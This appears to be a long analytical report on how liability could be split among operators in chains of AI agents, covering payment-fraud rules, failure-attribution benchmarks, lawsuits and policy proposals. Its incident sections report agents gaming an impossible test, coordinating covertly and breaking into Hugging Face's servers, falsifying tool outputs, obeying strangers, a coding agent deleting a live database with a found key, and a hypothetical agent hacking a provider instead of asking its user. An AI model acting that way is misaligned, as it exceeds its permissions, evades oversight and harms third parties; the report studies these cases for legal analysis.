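Two weaknesses in the scheme matter for any chain of companies. Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms* points out that the sending and receiving firms have no formal way to settle a disagreement about whether a victim deserved a refund. The sending firm decides, and the receiving firm pays half. The paper also says that payment firms serving businesses often pass their share on to those customers, which removes the firms' own reason to improve. A fixed share therefore affects only the company that ends up paying it once contracts have shifted the cost.

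### From payments to agents

Researchers could study these changes because the losses were numerous, similar, and already being recorded before the rules changed. A British bank transfer includes a code that identifies the receiving firm, so Frontier Economics could calculate each receiver's fraud rate from the senders' records. The birth study used millions of birth certificates. For chains of AI agents, nobody publishes how many handoffs take place between companies or how many go wrong, so nobody could tell whether a new liability rule had reduced errors or increased them. Payments by agents would be easiest to count first, since payment systems already record who sent and received the money.

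No country has tried a last-actor rule and then an orchestrator rule on the same kind of loss. The British evidence comes closest, and it supports the narrower claim that a company that has never paid for failures at the one step it handles may improve its controls once it has to pay a substantial share. It is weaker evidence on whether that share should be 50%, because Britain introduced the split and compulsory refunds on the same day.

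The card rule would be the simplest to copy. A payment protocol could place the loss on whichever operator couldn't send or verify a signed instruction from the user. Judging by the adoption of chip cards, operators would start using signatures quickly. But the protocol would also need a rule for failed signatures, because criminals could exploit an agent that accepts unsigned instructions whenever it can't read the signature, just as they can exploit a damaged chip.

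Regulators could make the effect of such a rule easier to measure by collecting error rates for a year beforehand and applying the rule to some kinds of payment first. The card networks gave petrol stations five extra years, which could have provided a comparison group, but the published debit card figures don't separate petrol stations from other shops.

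## Tests of whether the responsible agent can be identified

A rule that holds the operator at fault responsible works only if someone can find the fault, usually in the log of the run. Since 2025, computer scientists have tested how well language models can do this. On the best-known test, the best methods now name the right agent in about 70% of failures, up from about half. But these scores measure agreement with experts' labels, and the experts first had to decide whether an early mistake or a late one should count.

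### How the tests work

Researchers collect logs of failed runs, and experts label each with the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. A program then tries to identify both from the unlabeled log. Agent accuracy is the share of logs in which it identifies the right agent. Step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step, which is harder because one agent may act dozens of times.

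*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer practical research questions. An algorithm had assembled the teams of agents in 126 of the failures. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, including an orchestrator.

The researchers tried three ways of using the model GPT-4o. Showing it the whole log at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but its accuracy of 14.2% was barely better than the 12% or so expected from random guessing, averaged the same way.

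The methods did better over many failures than in single cases. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake. An insurer could therefore use a method to set premiums from hundreds of failures even if it is too unreliable to settle one claim.

### The label is a positional choice

When correcting any one of several mistakes would have prevented the failure, Zhang and colleagues label the earliest as the decisive error in Who&When. The label therefore depends partly on the order of the mistakes, and programs that score well on Who&When are good at applying this rule.

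Their definition favours blaming early mistakes in another way. It assumes that once the mistaken step is corrected, the later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this removes any separate mistakes by later agents, so an early agent is blamed even if a later one would have caused the run to fail anyway.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which each of the 220 failures in their collection, TraceElephant, became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, they blame the later agent. This is close to the old doctrine of last clear chance.

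The two conventions can assign fault to different companies. Suppose the orchestrator in the payment example supplies a wrong account number, a warning appears, and the payment agent skips its check. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the loss. The orchestrator is responsible under the Who&When convention, while the payment agent is responsible under the TraceElephant convention, provided that checking was its job. A program could therefore be perfectly accurate on one test and identify the wrong company on the other.

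Other researchers record every error they find instead of looking for a single decisive mistake. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts Who&When with one such collection, TRAIL. According to *CatchBench* (2026), TRAIL's annotators found 841 errors in 148 logs, or between five and six per log. Choosing one of them requires a rule about responsibility. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built such rules into their program for cases where correcting any of several steps might have prevented the failure. One of the rules distinguishes the agent that wrote a bad plan from the agent that carried it out. A court would treat the question of which agent is responsible as a legal one and might well answer it differently.

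*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that always choosing the last step found the labelled mistake in 2.3% of TraceElephant failures, and always choosing the first step found it in 5.5%. The last-step figure is low even though TraceElephant's convention can favour late mistakes. The last agent could still be at fault in more cases than this, because it may have made the decisive mistake at one of its earlier steps. Still, a last-actor rule would be hard to defend as a guess about where the error occurred.

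A strict orchestrator rule would also usually put liability on an operator whose agent was not at fault. Chen and colleagues found that orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system, while agents that browsed websites or edited code caused about half. Supporters of the rule therefore need a justification other than fault, such as ensuring that victims have someone to collect from.

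### What improved in 2026

In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest overall scores on Who&When among the 2026 studies discussed here. They trained a detector on successful runs to flag unusual steps in failed ones. A language model then read only the most suspicious fifth of the steps and the steps directly connected to them. This raised agent accuracy to 72.3% and step accuracy to 50.0%.

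*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) shortens the log in a different way. A program works backwards from the final answer, following recorded hand-offs and repeated details such as numbers or names. The model reads the steps found this way closely and gets a brief overview of the rest. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method scored 69.6% for identifying the responsible agent and 46.2% for identifying the step.

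In Luo and colleagues' results, newer models account for most of the progress in naming the responsible agent. Better selection of evidence helps more with finding the step where the failure arose. When GPT-4o was given the whole log at once and the correct answer to the task, it identified the agent in about 55% of failures and the step in about 10%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 66% and 28% with the same simple approach. Luo and colleagues' method raised Sonnet's agent score by only 4 points but its step score by 18.

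Better methods can also improve an older model's results. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o to trace how errors spread through a log, pick up to four candidate mistakes, and judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. In a weighted average across all 184 failures, their program identified the responsible agent 69% of the time and the faulty step about 45% of the time, without being given the correct answers.

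| Test | Failures | Best agent accuracy | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | The same 184 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | 220 natural failures with full logs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps | 54.2% | 23.6% |
| TracerTraj | Failures that researchers labelled automatically | 81.0% | 63.3% |

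The TraceElephant figures in the table are the averages Chen and colleagues report for their best method. The LongRCA row comes from Luo and colleagues. Their own method had the best step score, but an older method had the best agent score. These long logs probably resemble an extended business process more closely than those in Who&When do, and agent accuracy on them is about the same as it was on Who&When in 2025.

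### Why the scores are hard to compare

Even on the same test, a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one method is better. With 184 failure logs, the gap between 72.3% and 69.6% is five logs. Scores also depend on the model used. Liao and colleagues list published scores for an earlier method, CHIEF, that come to about 70% overall for identifying the responsible agent. When Luo and colleagues reran CHIEF, it scored 59% with one model and 62% with another.

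The kind of failure makes a much larger difference. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model on labelled failures from TracerTraj, and it has the highest scores in the table. When Duan and colleagues retrained and tested the same design on TraceElephant, it found the right step in only 18.8% of cases. Duan and colleagues' own program found 90.9% of the mistakes in Who&When Pro, where researchers had inserted an error into each run, but only 27.1% of those in TraceElephant, where the agents had failed by themselves.

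Inserted errors are convenient because researchers know where they put them, but they may also leave clues that a real mistake would not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 logs from one system in Who&When Pro. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a program could find the error without understanding the task. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs reached almost 100% accuracy, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when plausible reasoning was added to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

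The mix of inserted and natural failures in a test can also determine which method scores higher. On another collection, a simple program that used only the words in each step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The program did better on inserted errors, but it found 20.0% of natural failures while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. A court or insurer should give much more weight to results on natural failures, because the errors in real disputes occur naturally.

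### Whether experts agree

No program can be more reliable than the labels it is tested against, and experts often find the labelling difficult. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases and settled them by discussion.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Kim and colleagues kept the experts' disagreements instead of resolving them. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code.

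TraceElephant's annotators agreed more often. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their first-round agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps. But their task was different. Chen and colleagues asked for one agent and one step and had a rule for missed checks, while In and colleagues let their experts mark any number of steps and deliberately gave them no guiding perspective. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the lack of a shared standard of care, which contracts could supply by stating what each agent has to check.

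A study by In and colleagues concludes that earlier tests underestimated language models by accepting only one answer. When the researchers ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, the models' rankings were far closer to this ranking than random rankings were. This helps engineers, who can repair several steps. It is less useful for a rule that makes one operator pay, because the reasonable answers may implicate different companies.

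Cost is probably not the main obstacle to using human experts. The annotators used by In and colleagues needed about half an hour for a log from a hand-built system and a quarter of an hour for one from an automatically assembled team. For many disputed $1,000 payments, three experts could review the case for less than $1,000, but they might still disagree.

### Failures that belong to more than one agent

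MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues (2025), covers faults in system design, coordination between agents and the final checking of results. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST describes 14 types of failure across more than 1,600 logs and shows that poor coordination and design do as much harm as individual models' errors.

In many of these failures, blaming one agent is misleading. If a company gives a specialist agent contradictory instructions, the mistake visible in the log may be the specialist's. A hand-off can fail because the sender left out a detail and the recipient didn't ask for it. When a final check fails, there are usually at least two mistakes: the original error and the failure to catch it.

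Which of two agents is blamed matters little if one company ran both. But if two companies connected their agents without agreeing who would check what, blaming only one agent overlooks the fault the companies share. A court could then divide the loss by fault or, if it had the necessary facts, by a causal formula such as the Shapley value.

### What mistaken attribution does to incentives

Suppose four companies each run one agent in a chain, and exactly one agent is at fault for each failure, each equally often. A court charges the whole loss to the operator that an attribution program identifies. At the 2025 accuracy of 53.5%, the operator at fault expects to pay 53.5% of the loss. If the program's errors are spread evenly, each of the other three operators expects to pay 15.5%, which is 38 percentage points less.

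| Attribution | Operator at fault pays | Each blameless operator pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the four | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 points |
| Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 15.5% | 38.0 points |
| Who&When, best in 2026 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 63.1 points |
| LongRCA, best agent accuracy | 54.2% | 15.3% | 38.9 points |

The difference is the operator's incentive to take care when the run would have failed anyway because of someone else's error. The incentive is stronger when the operator's care would have prevented the loss, because the operator then saves everything it would have expected to pay. At 53.5% accuracy, it saves 53.5 cents for every dollar of loss it prevents, so a precaution is worth buying only if it prevents at least $1.87 of losses for each dollar it costs. At 72.3%, the threshold falls to $1.38.

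Under an equal split among the four, the threshold would be $4. Even the poor attribution of 2025 would therefore give operators about twice as much reason to take care as an equal split would. In the payment example, the orchestrator's operator would pay for the $10 check at either level of accuracy, because it prevents $50 of expected losses if the payment agent never checks. Mistaken attribution mostly discourages precautions that are only slightly worth their cost.

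The calculation assumes that the program is equally accurate for every agent, which seems unlikely. In Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' method found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of the log, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. If agent accuracy followed a similar pattern, operators whose agents act early would often escape liability. Suppose accuracy is 30% for the first agent and about 61% for each of the others. The average is still 53.5%, but the first operator would buy a precaution only if it prevented at least $3.33 of losses for each dollar spent.

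### Which records would help

Many logs contain only what each agent produced. Chen and colleagues also recorded the instructions and messages each agent received, its settings, its exchanges with tools, and the design of the system. With all of this, one of their methods identified the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. Without the instructions and messages, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. They fell to 54% and 17% when the researchers also removed the settings and system design.

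In the payment example, if the log records only that the agent sent $1,000 to the wrong account, nobody can tell whether the agent received that account number or changed it. A copy of the incoming message would show which happened. The agent's operator also needs a record of any warning the agent saw, because a correct input followed by an ignored warning would point to a different fault from a wrong input with no warning.

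Records of who assigned which task to whom are useful too. Luo and colleagues tested their program without the part that selects relevant steps by following hand-offs and repeated details. With one of their models, its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent on Who&When fell from 64.7% to 59.8%. The model could now choose from every step, but this evidently did not make up for losing the information about how they connect.

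In these studies, the researchers ran the systems themselves and could record anything. Recording would be harder in a chain that spans several companies. The sender and recipient could both keep a signed copy of the message at each hand-off, so that if either altered its copy later, the two would no longer match. They would also need to keep their agents' instructions and tool results, which may contain trade secrets or customers' data. An independent expert could examine these in confidence.

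### Who gains from a poor log

An operator that holds the log may prefer it to be incomplete. In TraceElephant, poor records reduced the accuracy of identifying the responsible agent from 66% to 54%. With the same drop in the four-company example, an operator at fault would expect to pay 12 percentage points less of the loss. When another operator is at fault, it would expect to pay 4 points more, because it would be wrongly blamed more often.

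Over many failures, these effects cancel out for an operator whose agent causes a quarter of them. An operator responsible for 40% of the failures would bear 30.8% of all losses instead of 33.2%, and one responsible for 10% would bear 19.2% instead of 16.8%. Poor logs therefore shift losses from careless operators to careful ones, and a company's willingness to keep good records may indicate how often its agent fails.

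The temptation is stronger after a loss. An operator that knows its agent made the mistake saves the 12 points by losing the record, even if it has usually been careful. It could also keep the records that clear its agent and discard the others. The orchestrator's operator has the best opportunity to do this because most messages pass through its system.

A log can be misleading even if nothing has been deleted from it. Xu and Gao's trained models lost much of their accuracy after the researchers added harmless-looking text to later steps. If operators knew that an insurer used a program with the same weakness, they could have their agents write logs that misled it. A test with honest logs would not show how accurate a program is when a company writes its logs to avoid paying.

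The law can reverse the incentive to discard logs by making an operator liable for the whole loss if it fails to produce records it should have kept. In the example, an operator at fault would then pay 100% of the loss if it discarded the log and an expected 66% if it kept the log. The EU directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence is a milder version of this rule. Proposed logging requirements would have the same effect only if they specified which inputs and hand-offs to record and gave a copy to someone other than the operator.

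## Failures of cooperating agents and the claims that followed

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators have reconstructed in unusual detail how the agents cooperated, and California has sued OpenAI. But one company ran every agent, so the case is a poor guide to dividing a loss among several parties. The best-known disputes that do involve several parties concern a single automated system, such as a car that steers itself or software that screens job applicants.

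### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found traces of each other in a shared software repository, which they turned into a message board. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

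By then the agents could produce the right answer to any task. Most joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked, because they had wrongly inferred that it would check how they got their answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and that hundreds of others were using that method within hours.

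One agent also became something like an orchestrator for the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the message board ran low on computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more resources, which assigned jobs to the other agents. METR estimates that this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

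OpenAI ran all the agents, so it would pay under every rule. The rules would give different results only if the agents had belonged to different companies. Suppose 700 companies had each run one attacking agent, and Hugging Face had lost $7 million (an invented figure). Under a last-actor rule, the company whose agent made the final intrusion would owe the whole sum. With hundreds of agents active at once, which company that was would be almost random.

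An orchestrator rule would charge the company whose agent had taken over the coordination. That company could not have prepared for the role, since nobody had assigned it to the agent. Most of the sampled agents had also received no work from the coordinating agent. If the companies split the loss equally, each would owe $10,000. The company whose agent found the way in might have prevented the entire $7 million loss, but doing so would have saved it only $10,000.

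Because OpenAI was the only operator, it would have kept all the money it saved in damages by isolating the agents properly or watching them more closely. This is a good reason to treat agents with one operator as one party, however many took part.

Other organisations contributed to these events. ExploitGym's developers had included impossible tasks, the repository's design did not keep users apart, and Hugging Face's servers had a flaw nobody had known about. Under shares by fault, OpenAI could raise all three points, but they would probably not reduce its share by much, because OpenAI chose the test and the repository and decided how to contain the agents.

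### What California alleges

OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the disclosure came on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly took responsibility a day later. It has since admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

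California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 as yet unidentified defendants. It invokes the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, and argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

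The state does not need to show which of the 700 agents did what. Under its theory, the fault lies in the decisions, made before the first message on the board, to remove safeguards, use a weak test environment and monitor it poorly. Neither the last agent nor the coordinating one matters much on this view. A victim could take the same approach to a chain with several operators by suing the company that set up the task, but would have to prove that the company was careless.

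California also isn't asking OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face, so even if it won completely, the case would not show how a court would divide a victim's loss. The penalties would be more like the charge for flagged errors in the payment example, which is due whether or not anyone loses money.

Accounts of the main model differ. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint demand by 15 states, refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The difference could matter in a claim for damages under product liability, which usually covers products that a company has put on the market, but a claim that OpenAI was a careless operator would not depend on it.

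Stan (2026) argues in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that it is legally unclear who is liable for such a break-in. That seems overstated in this case, since OpenAI is the obvious defendant and California law already bars it from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. What a victim would have to prove is less clear. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call it "a live legal question" whether the company responsible for an orchestrating agent should be strictly liable for a whole swarm of agents.

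Under a negligence rule, each publicised incident weakens the next operator's defence. As Blycha and colleagues explain, the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. An operator that knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions can't easily excuse itself by saying that its own agent acted unpredictably.

### Agents with different owners

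In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and put them on two chat servers. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The study distinguishes three parties: the owner, who sets up an agent and can change its permissions; non-owners, who can only send it messages; and the provider, which supplies the underlying model.

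Agents obeyed non-owners, mistook impersonators for their owners, and passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims to one another. In one case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to adopt rules from an online document that the non-owner could still edit. Rules added later led the agent to try to shut down other agents. The agent also shared the document with another agent.

If the second agent had followed those rules and deleted a customer's files, a last-actor rule would make that agent's owner pay for instructions that came from a stranger through somebody else's agent. An orchestrator rule would not clearly apply to anyone, because the stranger directed the agents without running one. The stranger is most to blame but has no position in the chain, so a rule based on position could hold the stranger liable only through recourse, which is worth little against someone anonymous.

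Setting shares by fault would at least take into account what each owner did. The first owner let an agent take standing instructions from strangers, and the second let an agent adopt rules from another agent without checking them. The provider may also deserve a share because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, its training shapes an agent's behaviour along with the owner's settings.

The study also found action loops, which a last-actor rule handles poorly. If two agents keep answering each other, which one acted last depends on when somebody stops them. If nobody makes a claim, each owner pays for the computing its own agent used. This roughly divides the loss and gives both owners some reason to set a spending limit.

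These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers were trying to break the agents and needed only one success to demonstrate a weakness. Several attempts failed. One agent, for instance, refused to help forge an email's sender. Humans also initiated most of the agents' actions, so the experiment is only a partial model of companies' agents trading with each other unattended.

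### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept the database with Railway, a cloud provider. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a login problem while working on a test version of the software. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test storage. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same place. Railway later recovered the data.

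Crane blamed Cursor for safeguards that failed and Railway for carrying out a destructive command without asking for confirmation. Critics replied that PocketOS had left a powerful key where an agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Anthropic was another possible target of blame because its model acted on a guess.

A last-actor rule would leave the loss with PocketOS, which ran the agent. If Railway's servers counted as an agent, Railway would pay instead, because its servers carried out the deletion. An orchestrator rule would leave the loss with PocketOS, since it set the task and no other company's agent directed the work. PocketOS's customers would also claim from it first, so whether it could recover anything from its suppliers would depend on recourse and on its contracts with them.

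Putting the whole loss on PocketOS would give it a strong reason to secure its keys and keep separate backups. But Railway would have no legal reason to delay deletions, even though one change by Railway could protect every customer from the same mistake. Railway did change its system after the incident to delay such deletions. Bad publicity seems to have been enough to prompt that change, but many failures get no publicity.

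### A driver and a carmaker

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and the company whose system he relied on. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and looked down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

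In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay its 33% share plus $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

The different rules would have divided the $129 million in compensation as follows:

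| Rule | Tesla's part | McGee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Shares by fault with several liability, as the jury decided | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |
| Joint and several liability with recourse | Up to $129 million, with a claim against McGee for $86.4 million | $86.4 million, if he can pay |
| Equal split | $64.5 million | $64.5 million |
| The party that delegated the work pays | Nothing | $129 million |
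| Last actor pays, if that is the driver | Nothing | $129 million |
| Last actor pays, if that is the car | $129 million | Nothing |

The last two rows show that a last-actor rule can be ambiguous even with only two parties. Autopilot was still steering just before the crash, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and could have braked. A court would have to decide which counted as the last act, and that choice alone would determine who bears the $129 million.

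McGee had settled with the victims before the trial, so the table's figures are not what he paid. Few drivers could pay $86.4 million, so when a jury puts most of the fault on an individual under several liability, the victims bear much of the loss. The punitive damages in this case more than made up for that loss, but courts award them only for especially bad conduct.

The case also depended partly on data from the crash. The Washington Post reported that Tesla said it couldn't find important data, and that an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Without that expert, the jury would have had much less evidence about what Autopilot had detected.

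### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would blame the nearest human for failures of systems that the human barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it.

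One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice for this situation. Public accounts tended to focus on the pilots' errors.

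In a later case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

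Vasquez and McGee were both careless, so neither is a pure case of blame without control. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road and his foot off the accelerator. The Miami jury also did not place all the blame on him. Elish's concept fits best when a person has the formal power to intervene but no realistic chance to use it.

Many companies ask an employee to approve what their agents do. A clerk who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has little more than a minute for each, and may see only the payee's name and the amount. If a last-actor rule treated the approval as the final act, the clerk's employer would bear the loss, even if another company's agent had supplied the wrong account number. Companies earlier in the chain could then protect themselves by passing work to someone else for approval, without making errors any less likely.

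A court could limit this by asking whether the approver had the time, information and authority to catch the error. But a positional rule is meant to avoid that inquiry. It might be simpler to ignore human approvals when identifying the last actor, unless the approver changed something.

### A hiring tool as the employer's agent

Many employers use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

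Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning legally on their behalf. Employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday's software, and federal discrimination law can hold an employer's agent directly liable. In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling awarded money or decided whether the software discriminated.

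Under a last-actor rule, fault would depend on a detail of the software. Workday acts last if the software rejects applicants by itself, but the employer acts last if the software only ranks them and a recruiter clicks "reject", even if the recruiter never looks below the top ten names. An orchestrator rule would put the fault on the employer, which designs the hiring process and chooses the tool.

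Lin's ruling allows a claim against the vendor without excusing the employer, which makes sense for prevention because liability for both gives each a reason to check its own part. Workday can test its software once for thousands of employers and see patterns across their applicants that no single employer could. But employers choose the requirements for each job, and some of those may be discriminatory however well the software works.

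The ruling is about the company that supplied a tool. Blycha and colleagues cite it next to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the defendant was the company using the tool. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument. Either the supplier or the user of a tool can therefore face a claim, although courts still have to work out how the two should share the loss.

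### Failures that stay private

The cases that become public are not representative. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all of them. The public knows about the Hugging Face attack partly because the victim was another technology company, which detected the attack and published its own account. A small business that loses $1,000 to a faulty payment agent is unlikely to do the same.

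Even the Hugging Face investigation had gaps. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs, but some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The agents had falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the records, although the falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to spot. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

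OpenAI also chose the dates and questions for that investigation and could remove confidential material from the report. METR says the report discloses every removal that was important to METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its choices about what to write and redact. The investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, although a negligence claim would depend heavily on that. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

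Other cases stay out of public view because they settle. Tesla turned down an offer to settle the *Benavides* case for $60 million. If it had accepted, there would have been no jury verdict dividing the fault. Companies that work together regularly have even more reason to settle privately, because a public trial could damage a profitable relationship.

None of these lawsuits involved several AI agents with independent operators. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, PocketOS used one agent, and the Tesla and Workday cases each concern one company's system. *Agents of Chaos* put agents in contact with strangers and with each other, but in a laboratory where nobody had a legal claim. The first disputes between operators may well concern small payments or bookings, which companies can resolve with a refund or private arbitration before a judge has to choose a rule.

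## Rules that lawyers and governments propose for chains of agents

Officials and legal scholars have begun to propose how courts should divide a loss among the operators of several AI agents, though courts may not have to do so for some time. These proposals are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tried any of them on a chain of agents. Most deal more with who should pay than with how companies would respond. Existing statutes settle much less than the proposals would.

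### Singapore's working group

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held discussions with a group of lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. Four of the 27 named members worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta, and none came from a consumer organisation. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records where the members agreed and disagreed, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

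The group tested the law on a hypothetical assistant that can operate a computer for its user, Alice. She keeps her personal details in a document at a cloud provider and tells the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. One night the agent has to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, but the cloud provider is down for maintenance. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledges that it should consult Alice, then notes that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. It hacks into the provider's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes the documents of strangers, some of whom later lose money to identity theft.

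The group asked what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done:

| Party | What it controls | Reasonable measures in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on the model's output | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses |
| Tool provider | The software that carries out clicks and typing | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
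| Company selling the assistant | Orchestration, choice of tools, permissions, approval steps | Test for unsafe behaviour, add safeguards, disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | Instructions, monitoring, approvals | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did; perhaps monitor it, though constant monitoring would be a heavy burden |
| Cloud provider | Little beyond its own security | Take standard security measures, as it did; perhaps guard against agents in particular |

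Everyone listed in the table may well have taken reasonable care without preventing the break-in. A negligence rule would then leave the loss with the victims. Even if the company selling the assistant was careless, a court might decide that the company owed no duty to a cloud provider it had no relationship with, or that hacking was too remote a consequence of booking a class. Some members replied that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted the risk. But that argument would make every harm foreseeable unless courts limited it to particular types of harm.

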